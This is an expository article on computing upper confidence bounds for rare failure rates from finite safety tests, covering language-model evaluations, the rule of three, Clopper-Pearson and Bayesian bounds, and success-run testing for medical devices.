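# Upper confidence bounds on rare failure rates from finite safety testing

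## Failure rates, trials and confidence: the background

Before releasing a language model, a developer samples 10,000 of its responses, checks each one for harmful content, and finds none. After release, the model will give a billion responses. To estimate how often it could still fail, statisticians usually calculate an upper confidence bound from the test results. This is a ceiling on the failure rate, given with a stated level of confidence. The method is much older than language models. Factories use it when they inspect a sample from a batch, and insurers use it when they have data on only a few deaths.

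The gap between 10,000 test responses and a billion deployed ones is realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. ChatGPT users alone sent about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, so a billion responses was less than half a day's traffic. If a model fails on average once in every 100,000 responses, it has about a 90% chance of showing no failures in the 10,000-response test, but it would give about 10,000 harmful responses in a billion.

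### What a failure rate belongs to

The failure rate is the probability that one trial, drawn from a stated distribution, produces the harmful outcome. A trial is the unit the tester counts as a pass or a failure, such as one response, one prompt, one run of an AI agent, or a whole campaign of attacks. The grader is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether a trial passed or failed.

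Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a failure rate is not a property of the model alone. An observed harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling protocol together. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even when the model stays the same.

Sampling settings alone can change a model's failure rate. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model repeatedly on one fixed prompt at two temperatures (temperature controls how often the model departs from its most probable next word). They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

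The definition of harm matters as much. Nazeri and colleagues allow the grader to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and these will not agree on every response. They also count a response as harmful if any opening stretch of it is harmful, so a model that gives dangerous instructions and then retracts them still fails. Jones and colleagues used three measures of a model revealing how to make a dangerous chemical: the probability of one specific sentence, the probability of a key word within that sentence, and the share of sampled answers in which the key word appeared anywhere. The second measure gives higher probabilities than the first for the same model and question.

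A measured failure rate can also depend heavily on what counts as one trial. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without wording designed to get round refusals. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next word. When they instead drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. Both figures are correct, but the second counts a request as a failure if any of its 10,000 answers is harmful. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer on each attempt has a 63% chance of meeting that condition. The unit of trial can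 also change how models compare, as Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate on single answers but a lower rate than Llama-3.1-8B, 63.9%, with 10,000 answers per request.

Jones and colleagues use the term elicitation probability for the chance that a fixed prompt produces the behaviour when the model answers it once. When the trial is a single response to a randomly drawn prompt, the failure rate is the average elicitation probability over prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand has an elicitation probability of 10% and all the others have practically zero. The failure rate per response is then one in 10,000. A model that fails one time in 10,000 on every prompt has the same failure rate, but an attacker who has found one of the first model's bad prompts can make that model fail in about one of every ten responses.

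The average also depends on which prompts go into it. The test distribution is the population of inputs the tester draws from, and the deployment distribution is the population that real use produces. Jones and colleagues assume that the two are the same to isolate the effect of scale. Even then, a model can pass its test and fail in use because use involves many more draws. Kaur lists three things a tester needs before reasoning from a test to deployment: enough trials, test inputs that represent deployment, and grounds for thinking that the model has some general safety rather than having learned to pass. A confidence bound addresses only the first, and drawing more samples from the wrong distribution does not supply the other two.

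### The binomial model

To get from a count of failures to a statement about the failure rate, one needs a model of how the count arises. The standard choice treats each trial like the toss of a badly unbalanced coin. If the failure rate is p and the tester runs n trials, the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. This is the binomial distribution, and it rests on four assumptions, each of which can fail in practice:

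- The tester fixes the number of trials in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until the tally looks good has not done so.
- Every draw has the same probability of failure. An update to the model or its safety filter halfway through the test would change it.
- The trials are independent, so one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. Fifty rewordings of a single prompt tend to pass or fail together.
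- Every label is correct. A grader that overlooks harm records failures as passes.

The second assumption holds if the tester picks a fresh prompt at random for every trial. Some prompts are more dangerous than others, but each trial still has the same chance of failure before its prompt is drawn. With a hand-picked set of prompts, there is no random draw for that probability to describe. The statistician Jerzy Neyman, who set out the theory of confidence intervals, wrote in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (Neyman, 1937) that conclusions about a population from a systematically selected sample are "as a rule, false".

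Nazeri and colleagues avoid much of the trouble by fixing the prompt. Each trial is then a fresh random answer from the same model to the same input, so a constant failure probability and independence hold almost by construction. But their bound covers only that prompt. A developer who wants a bound over all the prompts users might send also has to draw prompts at random, and needs some idea of the population to draw them from.

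A confidence bound also depends on how the reported results were selected, though this assumption doesn't appear in the formula. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a statistical model includes how the analysts chose which results to present. A laboratory that runs twenty test suites and publishes the cleanest one may have done every calculation correctly and still have a bound that means very little. Greenland and colleagues therefore regard a confidence interval as a best-case measure of uncertainty, one that accounts for random variation but assumes the rest of the model is correct.

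### The observed rate, the true rate and the bound

In the opening case, the observed rate is zero because there were no failures in 10,000 trials. The true rate, p, is a fixed number that cannot be observed directly. The upper confidence bound on p is calculated from the number of failures and the number of trials, n. When a test records no failures (a clean result), the 95% bound is about 3/n, or 3 in 10,000 here.

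Over a billion responses, the observed rate, the bound and the true rate can give very different numbers of harmful responses. The observed rate, taken at face value, would imply none, and the bound would allow about 300,000. Neither number is a forecast. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the model would give about 50,000 harmful responses. At that rate, about 61% of tests with 10,000 trials would show no failures, and most of the others would show exactly one, for an observed rate of 1 in 10,000, twice the true rate.

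The bound can change even if the true failure rate stays the same. It falls as trials without failures accumulate and jumps whenever a failure occurs, as in the run by Nazeri and colleagues at temperature 1.0. If a developer doubles the length of a test with no failures, the bound halves. The longer test doesn't make the model safer, but it lets the developer rule out more of the higher failure rates, given the assumptions above.

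### What the 95% refers to

Neyman described the use of confidence limits as three steps. The statistician makes the observations, calculates the limits by a rule chosen beforehand, and then states that the true value lies within them. If the rule has a confidence level of 95%, such statements will be correct about 95% of the time in the long run, even if they concern different problems. If a testing laboratory examined a thousand unrelated models for a thousand kinds of failure, at least about 950 of its upper bounds would lie at or above the true rates, as long as the assumptions held each time.

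So the 95% describes the procedure. Neyman asked whether the true value has that probability of lying between the limits once they have been calculated from the data, and his answer was "obviously in the negative". The true rate is a constant, so it is either below the calculated bound or above it, and the theory assigns no probability to the individual case.

This matters in practice. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true failure rate of 5 in 10,000, and each is tested on 10,000 independent trials. About 7 will show no failures, giving a bound of 3 in 10,000, and about 34 will show exactly one, giving a bound of about 4.7 in 10,000. These bounds are below the true rate, while the bounds for the remaining models, which show two or more failures, are above it. The bound is therefore too low in about 4% of the tests, within the permitted 5%, but it is too low in every test that shows no failures.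 Anyone who saw only those seven reports and read each as "95% likely to be below 3 in 10,000" would be wrong about all of them.

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this reading the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy". It confuses how often the procedure works, which the statistician knows before seeing the data, with what anyone knows afterwards. Their simplest example is a deliberately silly procedure for estimating an average from two measurements. It reports an interval containing every possible number if the first measurement is the larger, and an empty interval otherwise. This procedure captures the true value half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure, but anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it contains the true value.

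The mistake is very common, and even careful institutions come close to it. *What are confidence intervals?*, from the statistical handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, correctly explains the confidence level through repeated sampling, but also describes an interval as a range "likely to contain" the true value. Greenland and colleagues explain that calculating a range with a 95% probability of containing the true rate requires a prior distribution as well as the trial results. The prior distribution describes how probable different rates were before the test. For a new model and a rare harm, people can reasonably disagree about that distribution, and the trials alone will not settle the disagreement.

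A developer with one model and one test is left with a more modest reading, close to the one Greenland and colleagues favour, in which the bound separates failure rates that fit the result reasonably well from rates that fit it badly. If the true rate were above the 95% bound, a result with so few failures would turn up in fewer than 5% of tests. This reading only describes how surprising the data would be at a given rate. It is weaker than most people want, but it needs no prior.

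### One-sided and two-sided bounds

A two-sided confidence interval has a lower and an upper limit, and a one-sided interval has only one. Neyman noted that many practical questions concern a single limit. A seed merchant wants to guarantee a minimum share of germinating grains, while the buyer of a manufactured batch wants to know the maximum number of defective items it could contain.

A developer making a safety claim usually wants an upper bound, to say that the failure rate is no higher than some figure. The claim still holds if the true rate is far lower. A lower bound is useful for showing that a model fails at least a certain fraction of the time. Nazeri and colleagues focus mostly on lower bounds, because ordinary sampling gives a lower bound of zero whenever it finds no failures.

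The choice between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval affects the published number. A 95% one-sided upper bound applies the whole 5% allowance for error to the risk that the limit is too low. A standard two-sided interval splits the allowance into 2.5% for each end, which makes its upper limit higher. After 10,000 trials with no failures, the one-sided limit is 3.0 in 10,000 and the two-sided limit is 3.7 in 10,000. *One-Sided Confidence Interval*, guidance from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, therefore recommends the one-sided kind to anyone who wants the tightest upper limit. Nazeri and colleagues split the allowance even when they have observed no failures, so their formula gives the higher figure. Two laboratories could thus report different 95% bounds from identical results, and a reader who does not know which kind each used might conclude that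 one model is safer than the other.

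## The upper bound after zero or a few failures

### Deriving the rule of three

In the opening case, 10,000 responses showed no failures. Setting k to zero in the binomial formula gives the chance of a clean result in n trials, (1 − p)^n. When p is tiny, the chance is close to 1, and a clean result does nothing to rule that rate out. As p grows, the chance shrinks. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which it has shrunk to 5%:

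(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher rate would produce a clean result in fewer than 5% of tests. For n = 10,000, the formula gives 2.995 in 10,000.

Few people can take a ten-thousandth root in their heads, and the rule of three replaces it with a division. Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

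For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 2.996 and p ≈ 3/n.

Both shortcuts err in the same direction. The exact value of −ln(1 − p) is always slightly greater than p, and 3 is slightly greater than 2.996, so 3/n is always a little above the exact bound. Someone who uses the rule therefore overstates the highest plausible failure rate, by an amount that matters only in very small tests:

| Trials, none failed | Exact 95% bound | 3/n | Overstatement, relative to the exact bound |
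|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 15.9% |
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% | 5.2% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | 0.2% |

Beyond a few hundred trials, the error is much smaller than any reasonable doubt about whether the trials are independent or the grader is accurate.

The rule became widely known through medicine, where doctors have to judge the risk of complications they have never seen. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, published in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1983. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also credit a 1981 note by Louis in a statistics journal, and they retell one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue easier to see on a scan) that caused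 a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent covered 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent. Even with the old agent, there is about a 78% chance that none of 167 patients would have a serious reaction, so the report gives very little reason to think the new one is safer.

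Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero, but only for samples of more than 30 patients. Many medical studies gave no confidence interval when no complications occurred. Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997) noted in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* that the usual approximate formulas cannot be applied when there are no adverse events, which is when readers most need to know how large the risk could still be.

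### Other confidence levels

The 3 in the rule comes from the choice of 95% confidence. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the numerator as −ln α, where α is the permitted share of errors. The numerator is about 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, so after 10,000 trials without a failure, the 99% bound is about 4.6 in 10,000. Because the numerator grows logarithmically as α shrinks, going from 95% to 99% confidence cuts the permitted errors to a fifth but raises the bound by only about half.

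For a two-sided 95% interval, with 2.5% at each end, the numerator is −ln 0.025, or about 3.7. Writers use "95% confidence interval" for both this interval and the one-sided one. Eypasch and colleagues call 3/n the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, while the exact formula in McGrath and Burke (2021), *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, gives 3.7/n. A reader who compares the two may think the rule of three is a fifth too low. The numerators also differ at 99%, the level Nazeri and colleagues use in their example, where the one-sided numerator is 4.6 and the two-sided one is 5.3.

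Testers need to choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before they see the failure count. Planning a two-sided interval and switching to the one-sided bound after a clean test makes the procedure exceed its stated error rate, even though a lower limit of zero seems to need no allowance for error. Suppose a test has 10,000 trials and the true failure rate is just above 3 in 10,000. About 5% of such tests will be clean, and the one-sided bound will then be slightly too low. About another 1.2% will show eight or more failures, and the lower limit of the two-sided interval will then be too high. The combined procedure is therefore wrong about 6.2% of the time, more than the 5% allowed at 95% confidence.

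Safety tests also tend to look for several kinds of harm at once. If a test covers 20 categories and the developer wants one 95% confidence statement about every category with no failures, the 5% chance of error must be divided among the categories. An equal split gives each category 0.25%, and the numerator of the bound becomes ln(20/0.05), or about 6.0. With 95% confidence, every harm that did not appear in 10,000 trials then has a rate below 6 in 10,000. If five of the 20 harms did appear, Colombi and colleagues warn that correcting only for the remaining 15 loses the stated confidence, because the choice of which categories to bound then depends on the data. They derive somewhat tighter bounds that adapt to the other categories' counts, but prove that under any valid method the bound must grow with the logarithm of the number of unseen categories.

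A developer who expects only clean results can avoid the correction by deciding in advance to count a response as a failure if it shows any of the 20 harms. After a clean test, the 3/n bound applies to the combined rate, and therefore to each category, since no category's rate can exceed the combined rate. The corrected bound, with its larger numerator, is useful when some harms are common enough to dominate the combined count.

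### When the test records failures

Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. It uses the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound, with one change. Instead of the chance of no failures, the tester calculates the chance of k or fewer, and looks for the rate at which this equals 5%:

sum over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.05

The sum runs over "k or fewer" because the chance of any exact count is small in a long test, even at the rate that fits the data best. At a true rate of 5%, for example, a test of 10,000 trials has less than a 2% chance of producing exactly 500 failures, but that is no reason to reject 5% after observing 500. To rule out a high rate, the tester needs to know how often that rate would produce a result at least as reassuring as the one observed, meaning k or fewer failures.

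For k above zero, there is no simple formula for the upper bound, but statistical software can compute it as the 95th percentile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. To see why, suppose each trial gets a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and fails if its number is below p. Each trial then fails with probability p. The test has k or fewer failures exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest of the n numbers is above p. That number follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, so the chance of k or fewer failures is the chance that it exceeds p. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is the distribution's 95th percentile. With k = 0, this again gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

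When n is large and p is small, the binomial distribution is very close to the Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of failures, np. The bound is then a fixed number divided by n, as in the rule of three. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) uses the link between the Poisson and chi-squared distributions for this kind of calculation. For a one-sided 95% bound after k failures, the numerator is half the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2(k + 1) degrees of freedom.

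| Failures, k | Numerator, one-sided 95% bound | Numerator, upper end of two-sided 95% interval | One-sided bound divided by observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.69 | – |
| 1 | 4.74 | 5.57 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 7.22 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 8.77 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 10.24 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 11.67 | 2.1 |

If the developer finds 2 harmful responses in 10,000, the observed rate is 0.02% and the upper bound is 6.30 in 10,000, or 0.063%. If the true rate were equal to that bound, the test would produce 6.3 failures on average. The chance of seeing none would be about 0.2%, exactly one about 1.2%, and exactly two about 3.6%, so the chance of seeing two or fewer would be 5%. Over a billion responses, the observed rate would mean 200,000 harmful ones, and a rate at the bound would mean 630,000.

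Each failure raises the numerator by more than one, but by less each time. The first adds about 1.75 and the fifth about 1.36. The bound is nearly five times the observed rate after one failure and about twice the observed rate after five. A test with a handful of failures therefore has a higher bound than a clean test of the same length, but it gives a much better idea of the actual rate.

### Other methods on the same data

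Several other methods are common, and some work badly at low rates. The table gives 95% one-sided upper bounds, in failures per 10,000 trials, for the two results above.

| Method | 0 failures in 10,000 | 2 failures in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Normal approximation (Wald) | 0 | 4.3 |
| Bootstrap | 0 | 5 |
| Wilson | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| Agresti-Coull | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Jeffreys | 1.9 | 5.5 |
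| Hoeffding | 122 | 124 |

The normal approximation, the formula in most introductory textbooks, adds a multiple of the estimated standard error, the square root of p̂(1 − p̂)/n, to the observed failure rate p̂. With no failures, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the upper bound is also zero. For the earlier example of a model that fails once in 100,000 responses, about 90% of tests would give this incorrect bound.

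The normal approximation is still unreliable after a few failures. At a true rate of 4.5 in 10,000, about 17% of tests show two failures or fewer, and the approximation then gives a bound that is too low. Brown and colleagues found that its reliability can also change abruptly with the number of trials. At a true rate of 0.5%, the nominal 95% two-sided interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The extra trial pushes the upper limit for a single failure just below 0.5%, so the interval no longer contains the true rate in any test with one failure, and these are about 15% of all tests. Many textbooks warn against using the approximation for rates near zero, but Brown and colleagues showed that several of the conditions those books set for its use do not make it reliable.

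The bootstrap, which is useful for complicated statistics, imitates repeated testing by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the observed results. If those results are 10,000 passes, every sample contains only passes, and the interval again has zero width. If they include two failures, about 94.7% of samples contain four or fewer failures, just short of 95%, and about 98.3% contain five or fewer. The 95% upper bound is therefore 5 in 10,000, well below the exact bound.

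Wilson's 1927 method keeps the normal approximation but calculates the spread from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so observing no failures no longer makes the spread zero. The Agresti-Coull method adds a few imaginary failures and passes to the data, about 1.4 of each for a one-sided 95% bound, and then uses the textbook formula. The Jeffreys interval comes from a Bayesian calculation with a prior distribution that puts extra weight near 0 and 1. Brown and colleagues recommend these three over both the textbook formula and the exact interval because, on average, they contain the true rate about as often as their stated confidence, or slightly more often for Agresti-Coull.

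That average offers little reassurance for a safety claim about a rare failure, because Brown and colleagues average over all possible rates from 0 to 1, and rates below 1 in 1,000 barely affect the result. They also study two-sided intervals, where errors at the two ends can partly offset each other. *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (2009) explains that one-sided bounds can be harder to get right because the distribution of the observed rate is skewed. After 10,000 trials with no failures, the one-sided Jeffreys bound is 1.9 in 10,000. If the true rate is just above that, nearly 15% of tests will have no failures and give a bound that is too low, almost three times the permitted 5%. The worst case for Wilson's bound is about 6.7%. Brown and colleagues recognized the problem with the Jeffreys limit at zero failures and proposed using the exact two-sided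 limit in that case only.

Hoeffding's inequality has the opposite problem. It gives a guaranteed bound of

k/n + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

and applies to any independent scores between 0 and 1, including graded harm scores that the binomial model cannot handle. To cover all of those, it has to allow for the largest possible variation, which occurs when failures and passes are equally common. The added term also shrinks only with the square root of n. For 10,000 clean trials it comes to 1.2%, about 41 times the exact bound of 0.03%, and it would take a clean test of more than 16 million trials to bring it down to 0.03%.

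In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) let a language model answer a question only when a measure of its uncertainty is below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, they try several on labelled answers, calculate an upper bound on the error rate among the answers each would let through, and keep the most permissive one whose bound is acceptable. Their proof divides the error allowance by the number of cut-offs tried, for the same reason that a test of 20 harms needs a larger numerator. The algorithm they print omits this division, so the proof does not cover it as written. They offer both the Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson formulas for the bound, and suggest Clopper-Pearson when few answers get through. There is little reason to choose Hoeffding when labels are pass-or-fail and failures are rare.

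### What the exact guarantee costs

Statisticians often criticise the Clopper-Pearson method for being too cautious. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user insists on a strict guarantee. The method is cautious because failures are whole numbers, so the bound can take only certain values. After 10,000 trials, it can be 3.0, 4.7 or 6.3 in 10,000, and so on. If the true rate is below 3.0 in 10,000, the bound is never too low. If the true rate is just above 3.0, the bound is too low whenever a test has no failures, which happens 5% of the time. As the true rate rises further, tests without failures become rarer, and the chance of error falls to about 0.9% just below 4.7. It then jumps back to 5%, because the bound is now too low after a single failure as well. The chance of error therefore reaches the full 5% allowed only at a few isolated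 rates.

The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound can be too low in fewer than the allowed 5% of tests, but lowering it to use the rest of that allowance would cause too many errors at some true rates. Suppose a rule gives an upper bound of 2.5 in 10,000 after 10,000 trials with no failures. If the true rate is 2.7 in 10,000, about 6.7% of tests will have no failures, and the bound will be too low in all of them, which exceeds the 5% limit. The same argument rules out any bound below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after n trials with no failures. It also applies when there are failures, as long as the rule never gives a lower bound for a higher failure count. Among such rules, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is therefore the lowest that stays within the 5% limit at every true rate. The Wilson and Jeffreys bounds are lower after a test with no failures only because they exceed that limit at some true rates.

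The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is somewhat more conservative than necessary because it combines two separate one-sided tests. At 95% confidence, each test is allowed a 2.5% error rate, and any part that one test leaves unused can't be transferred to the other. Agresti and Min (2001) show in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* that building the interval from a single two-sided test is less conservative and still keeps the guarantee. A developer who only wants an upper bound needs just one one-sided test, so much of the criticism in the literature does not apply to the usual safety claim.

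When testing does produce failures, a two-sided estimate of the rate can require substantially more trials with Clopper-Pearson than with approximate methods. McGrath and Burke calculated how many trials each method needs for a margin of error equal to 40% of the anticipated rate. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, Clopper-Pearson needs about 340,000 trials, while the normal approximation, Wilson and Agresti-Coull need 240,000 to 260,000. Tests of those sizes would produce 24 to 34 failures on average, enough for the approximations to work reasonably well. When McGrath and Burke judged the methods by both precision and how often the intervals contained the true rate, all four performed fairly similarly.

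Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, observes that most methodological research has concerned approximate intervals, while practitioners continue to use exact ones, Clopper-Pearson far more than any other. For upper bounds on rare failures, exact intervals seem the better choice. After zero failures, Wilson's upper bound is only about a tenth lower than the exact one, and a developer who reports the exact bound doesn't have to show that an approximation was good enough.

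### Starting from a prior

The Bayesian approach combines the test result with a prior distribution. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally probable. After n clean trials, the probability of each rate is then proportional to its chance of producing a clean result, (1 − p)^n. This is the Beta(1, n + 1) distribution. Under it, the probability that the failure rate exceeds some value x is (1 − x)^(n + 1), and setting this to 5% gives

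x = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

The Bayesian limit equals the exact confidence bound for a test with one more trial without a failure. In the contrast-agent example, the approximate figure is 3/168 instead of 3/167, a difference that Winkler and colleagues note has no practical importance. But if one accepts the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below the Bayesian limit, which cannot be said of the confidence bound.

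The uniform prior gives a 50% probability to failure rates above one half and only a 0.03% probability to rates below 3 in 10,000. Few developers would have believed that about a model they were preparing to release. The uniform prior is appealing because it seems to add no information, but other priors that also seem to add none give different answers. Winkler and colleagues compared symmetric beta priors, Beta(a, a), with a between 0 and 1. The uniform prior has a = 1 and the Jeffreys prior has a = 0.5. With no reactions in 167 patients, the 95% upper limit is 1.8% under the uniform prior and about 1.1% under the Jeffreys prior, and it approaches zero as a does.

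After n trials with no failures, the uniform prior gives an upper limit of about 3.0/n and the Jeffreys prior about 1.9/n, so the first stays more than one and a half times the second however long the test is. In most statistical problems, enough data makes such differences disappear. Here they persist because the first parameter of the beta distribution acts like a count of failures. It starts at 1 for the uniform prior and 1/2 for the Jeffreys prior, and a clean test adds nothing to it.

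Real prior knowledge can move the limit much further. A Beta(1, b) prior has the same effect as b extra clean trials and gives a limit of about 3/(n + b). A developer who used b = 10,000 because of an earlier model's record would halve the limit after 10,000 clean trials, to 1.5 in 10,000. However, the developer cannot tell from the new test whether the earlier model is similar enough for its record to count. A more pessimistic Beta(2, 1) prior has roughly the effect of one earlier failure and raises the limit after the same trials to 4.7 in 10,000.

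Winkler and colleagues argue for using such knowledge. For the new contrast agent, they suggest a prior with an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both judgements. After 167 patients with no reactions, this prior leads to a 95% upper limit of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. They also varied the strength of the prior from the equivalent of 1 patient to 5,000, keeping the average at 0.15%, and the limit never rose above 0.4%.

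The prior accounts for much of these large reductions. Its own 95% limit, before any patient data, is already less than half of 1.8%. Its shape also implies much more than the two judgements behind it. A beta distribution with a first parameter as small as 0.042 has most of its weight extremely close to zero, and this one gives a probability of about 66% that the new agent's risk is below one in a million. Nothing about the old agent, with its 1,500 reactions per million, supports that. Anyone who reports a Bayesian limit for a rare failure should therefore state what the prior implies about very low rates, as well as its average.

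Winkler and colleagues make the stronger point that a cautious upper bound can lead to a less cautious answer when it is used in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for certain rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The probability that she had the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, for which the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000. For a disorder that affects about 1 in 250,000 babies, using that bound makes the probability that she was ill just under 2%. The bound is deliberately high, and a higher false-positive rate makes illness look less likely after a positive result. Using the observed false-positive rate of zero would have made her illness certain. Winkler and colleagues instead used a prior based on information about the test and the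 advice of medical experts, which gave an average false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% probability that she was ill.

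## Success-run testing and the 95/95 convention

Engineers who test physical products usually need the calculation in reverse, starting with an acceptable failure rate and working out how many units to test. *Determining Reliability Requirements and Testing Costs in the Early Stages* (Eubanks, 2010) describes a typical case, in which a systems engineer has a single-use auto-injector that "needs to be 95% reliable" and asks how many to test. The project manager asks what the testing will cost and adds that marketing says none of the injectors can fail.

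Reliability here is one minus the failure rate, so 95% reliability means a failure rate of one in 20. The standards organisation ASTM defines it as the probability that a product will work after a specified duration or amount of use, under specified conditions. An injector's reliability at room temperature can therefore differ from its reliability after a winter in a car.

### From a target to a number of trials

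A product passes a success-run test only if a preset number of trials all succeed. The number comes from the zero-failure equation, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, with the required reliability R in place of 1 − p and 1 − C in place of 0.05, where C is the confidence level. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

rounded up to a whole number. The trade magazine Quality Digest calls this formula one of the most common ways to justify the size of a pass-or-fail test.

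| Confidence | Reliability | Result of the formula | Trials, none failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 21.9 | 22 |
| 95% | 90% | 28.4 | 29 |
| 95% | 95% | 58.4 | 59 |
| 95% | 99% | 298.1 | 299 |

The third row is the 95/95 test. Its result has to be rounded up to 59 trials because 58 clean trials give only 94.9% confidence. The required number of trials depends much more on reliability than on confidence. Raising confidence from 90% to 95% adds seven trials to the 90/90 test, but raising reliability from 95% to 99% multiplies the number of trials in the 95/95 test by five.

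The shorthand is ambiguous when the two numbers differ, because writers disagree about which comes first. A test for 95% confidence and 90% reliability takes 29 trials, while one for 90% confidence and 95% reliability takes 45.

### Plans that allow failures

Engineers often choose success-run tests because allowing no failures minimizes the number of units they need to test (Schenkelberg, 2015), but good products often fail these tests. A product with a true failure rate of 1%, a fifth of what 95/95 allows, has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 1,150.

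A longer test can allow a few failures and still support the 95/95 claim. The tester picks the number of trials so that a product with a 5% failure rate would stay within the allowance at most 5% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 5% | Chance of passing if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 5.0% | 87% |
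| 3 | 153 | 4.9% | 93% |

All four plans are about equally likely to reject a bad product, but those that test more units are much more likely to pass a good one. A manufacturer who is confident in a product but expects an occasional failure may therefore prefer to pay for 153 units.

Each plan is valid only if the tester chooses it before the test starts and does not switch plans according to the results. Suppose a company runs 59 trials, sees one failure, and adds another 34 to reach the 93-trial plan. This gives the company two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 4.8% to 7.5% if the true failure rate is 5%. If it is also willing to extend the test to 124 and then 153 trials, the probability reaches 10.6%, more than twice the 5% allowed at 95% confidence.

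After a failure, a tester may also be tempted to keep the number of trials and lower the confidence. If one of 22 units fails in a 90/90 test, the result still supports 90% reliability, but with only 66% confidence. Accendo Reliability, a site for reliability engineers, advises against changing the confidence level after a failure. A tester who planned 59 trials and saw one failure can instead report that the product failed the 95/95 test and give the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate, which is 7.8%.

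### What the medical device rules require

Medical device makers usually choose the levels according to how badly a failure could hurt someone. A company might keep confidence at 95% and require 90% reliability where a failure would be a nuisance, 95% where it could injure a patient, and 99% where it could kill. Those levels require testing 29, 59 and 299 units, respectively. The numbers vary between companies. An engineer who posts as DesignAssurance on a forum for quality specialists was testing an electrical device that had to survive 1,000 cycles of use. The employer's internal procedures classed a failure as high risk, so the test needed about 59 samples.

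US law does not set that number. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), in force since 2 February 2026, incorporates ISO 13485:2016, the international quality management standard for device companies. ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to plan their design tests and, where appropriate, to include statistical techniques with a rationale for the sample size, but it does not set a confidence level or a reliability. ISO 14971, the companion standard on risk management, requires manufacturers to estimate the severity and probability of each harm and compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk that they write themselves.

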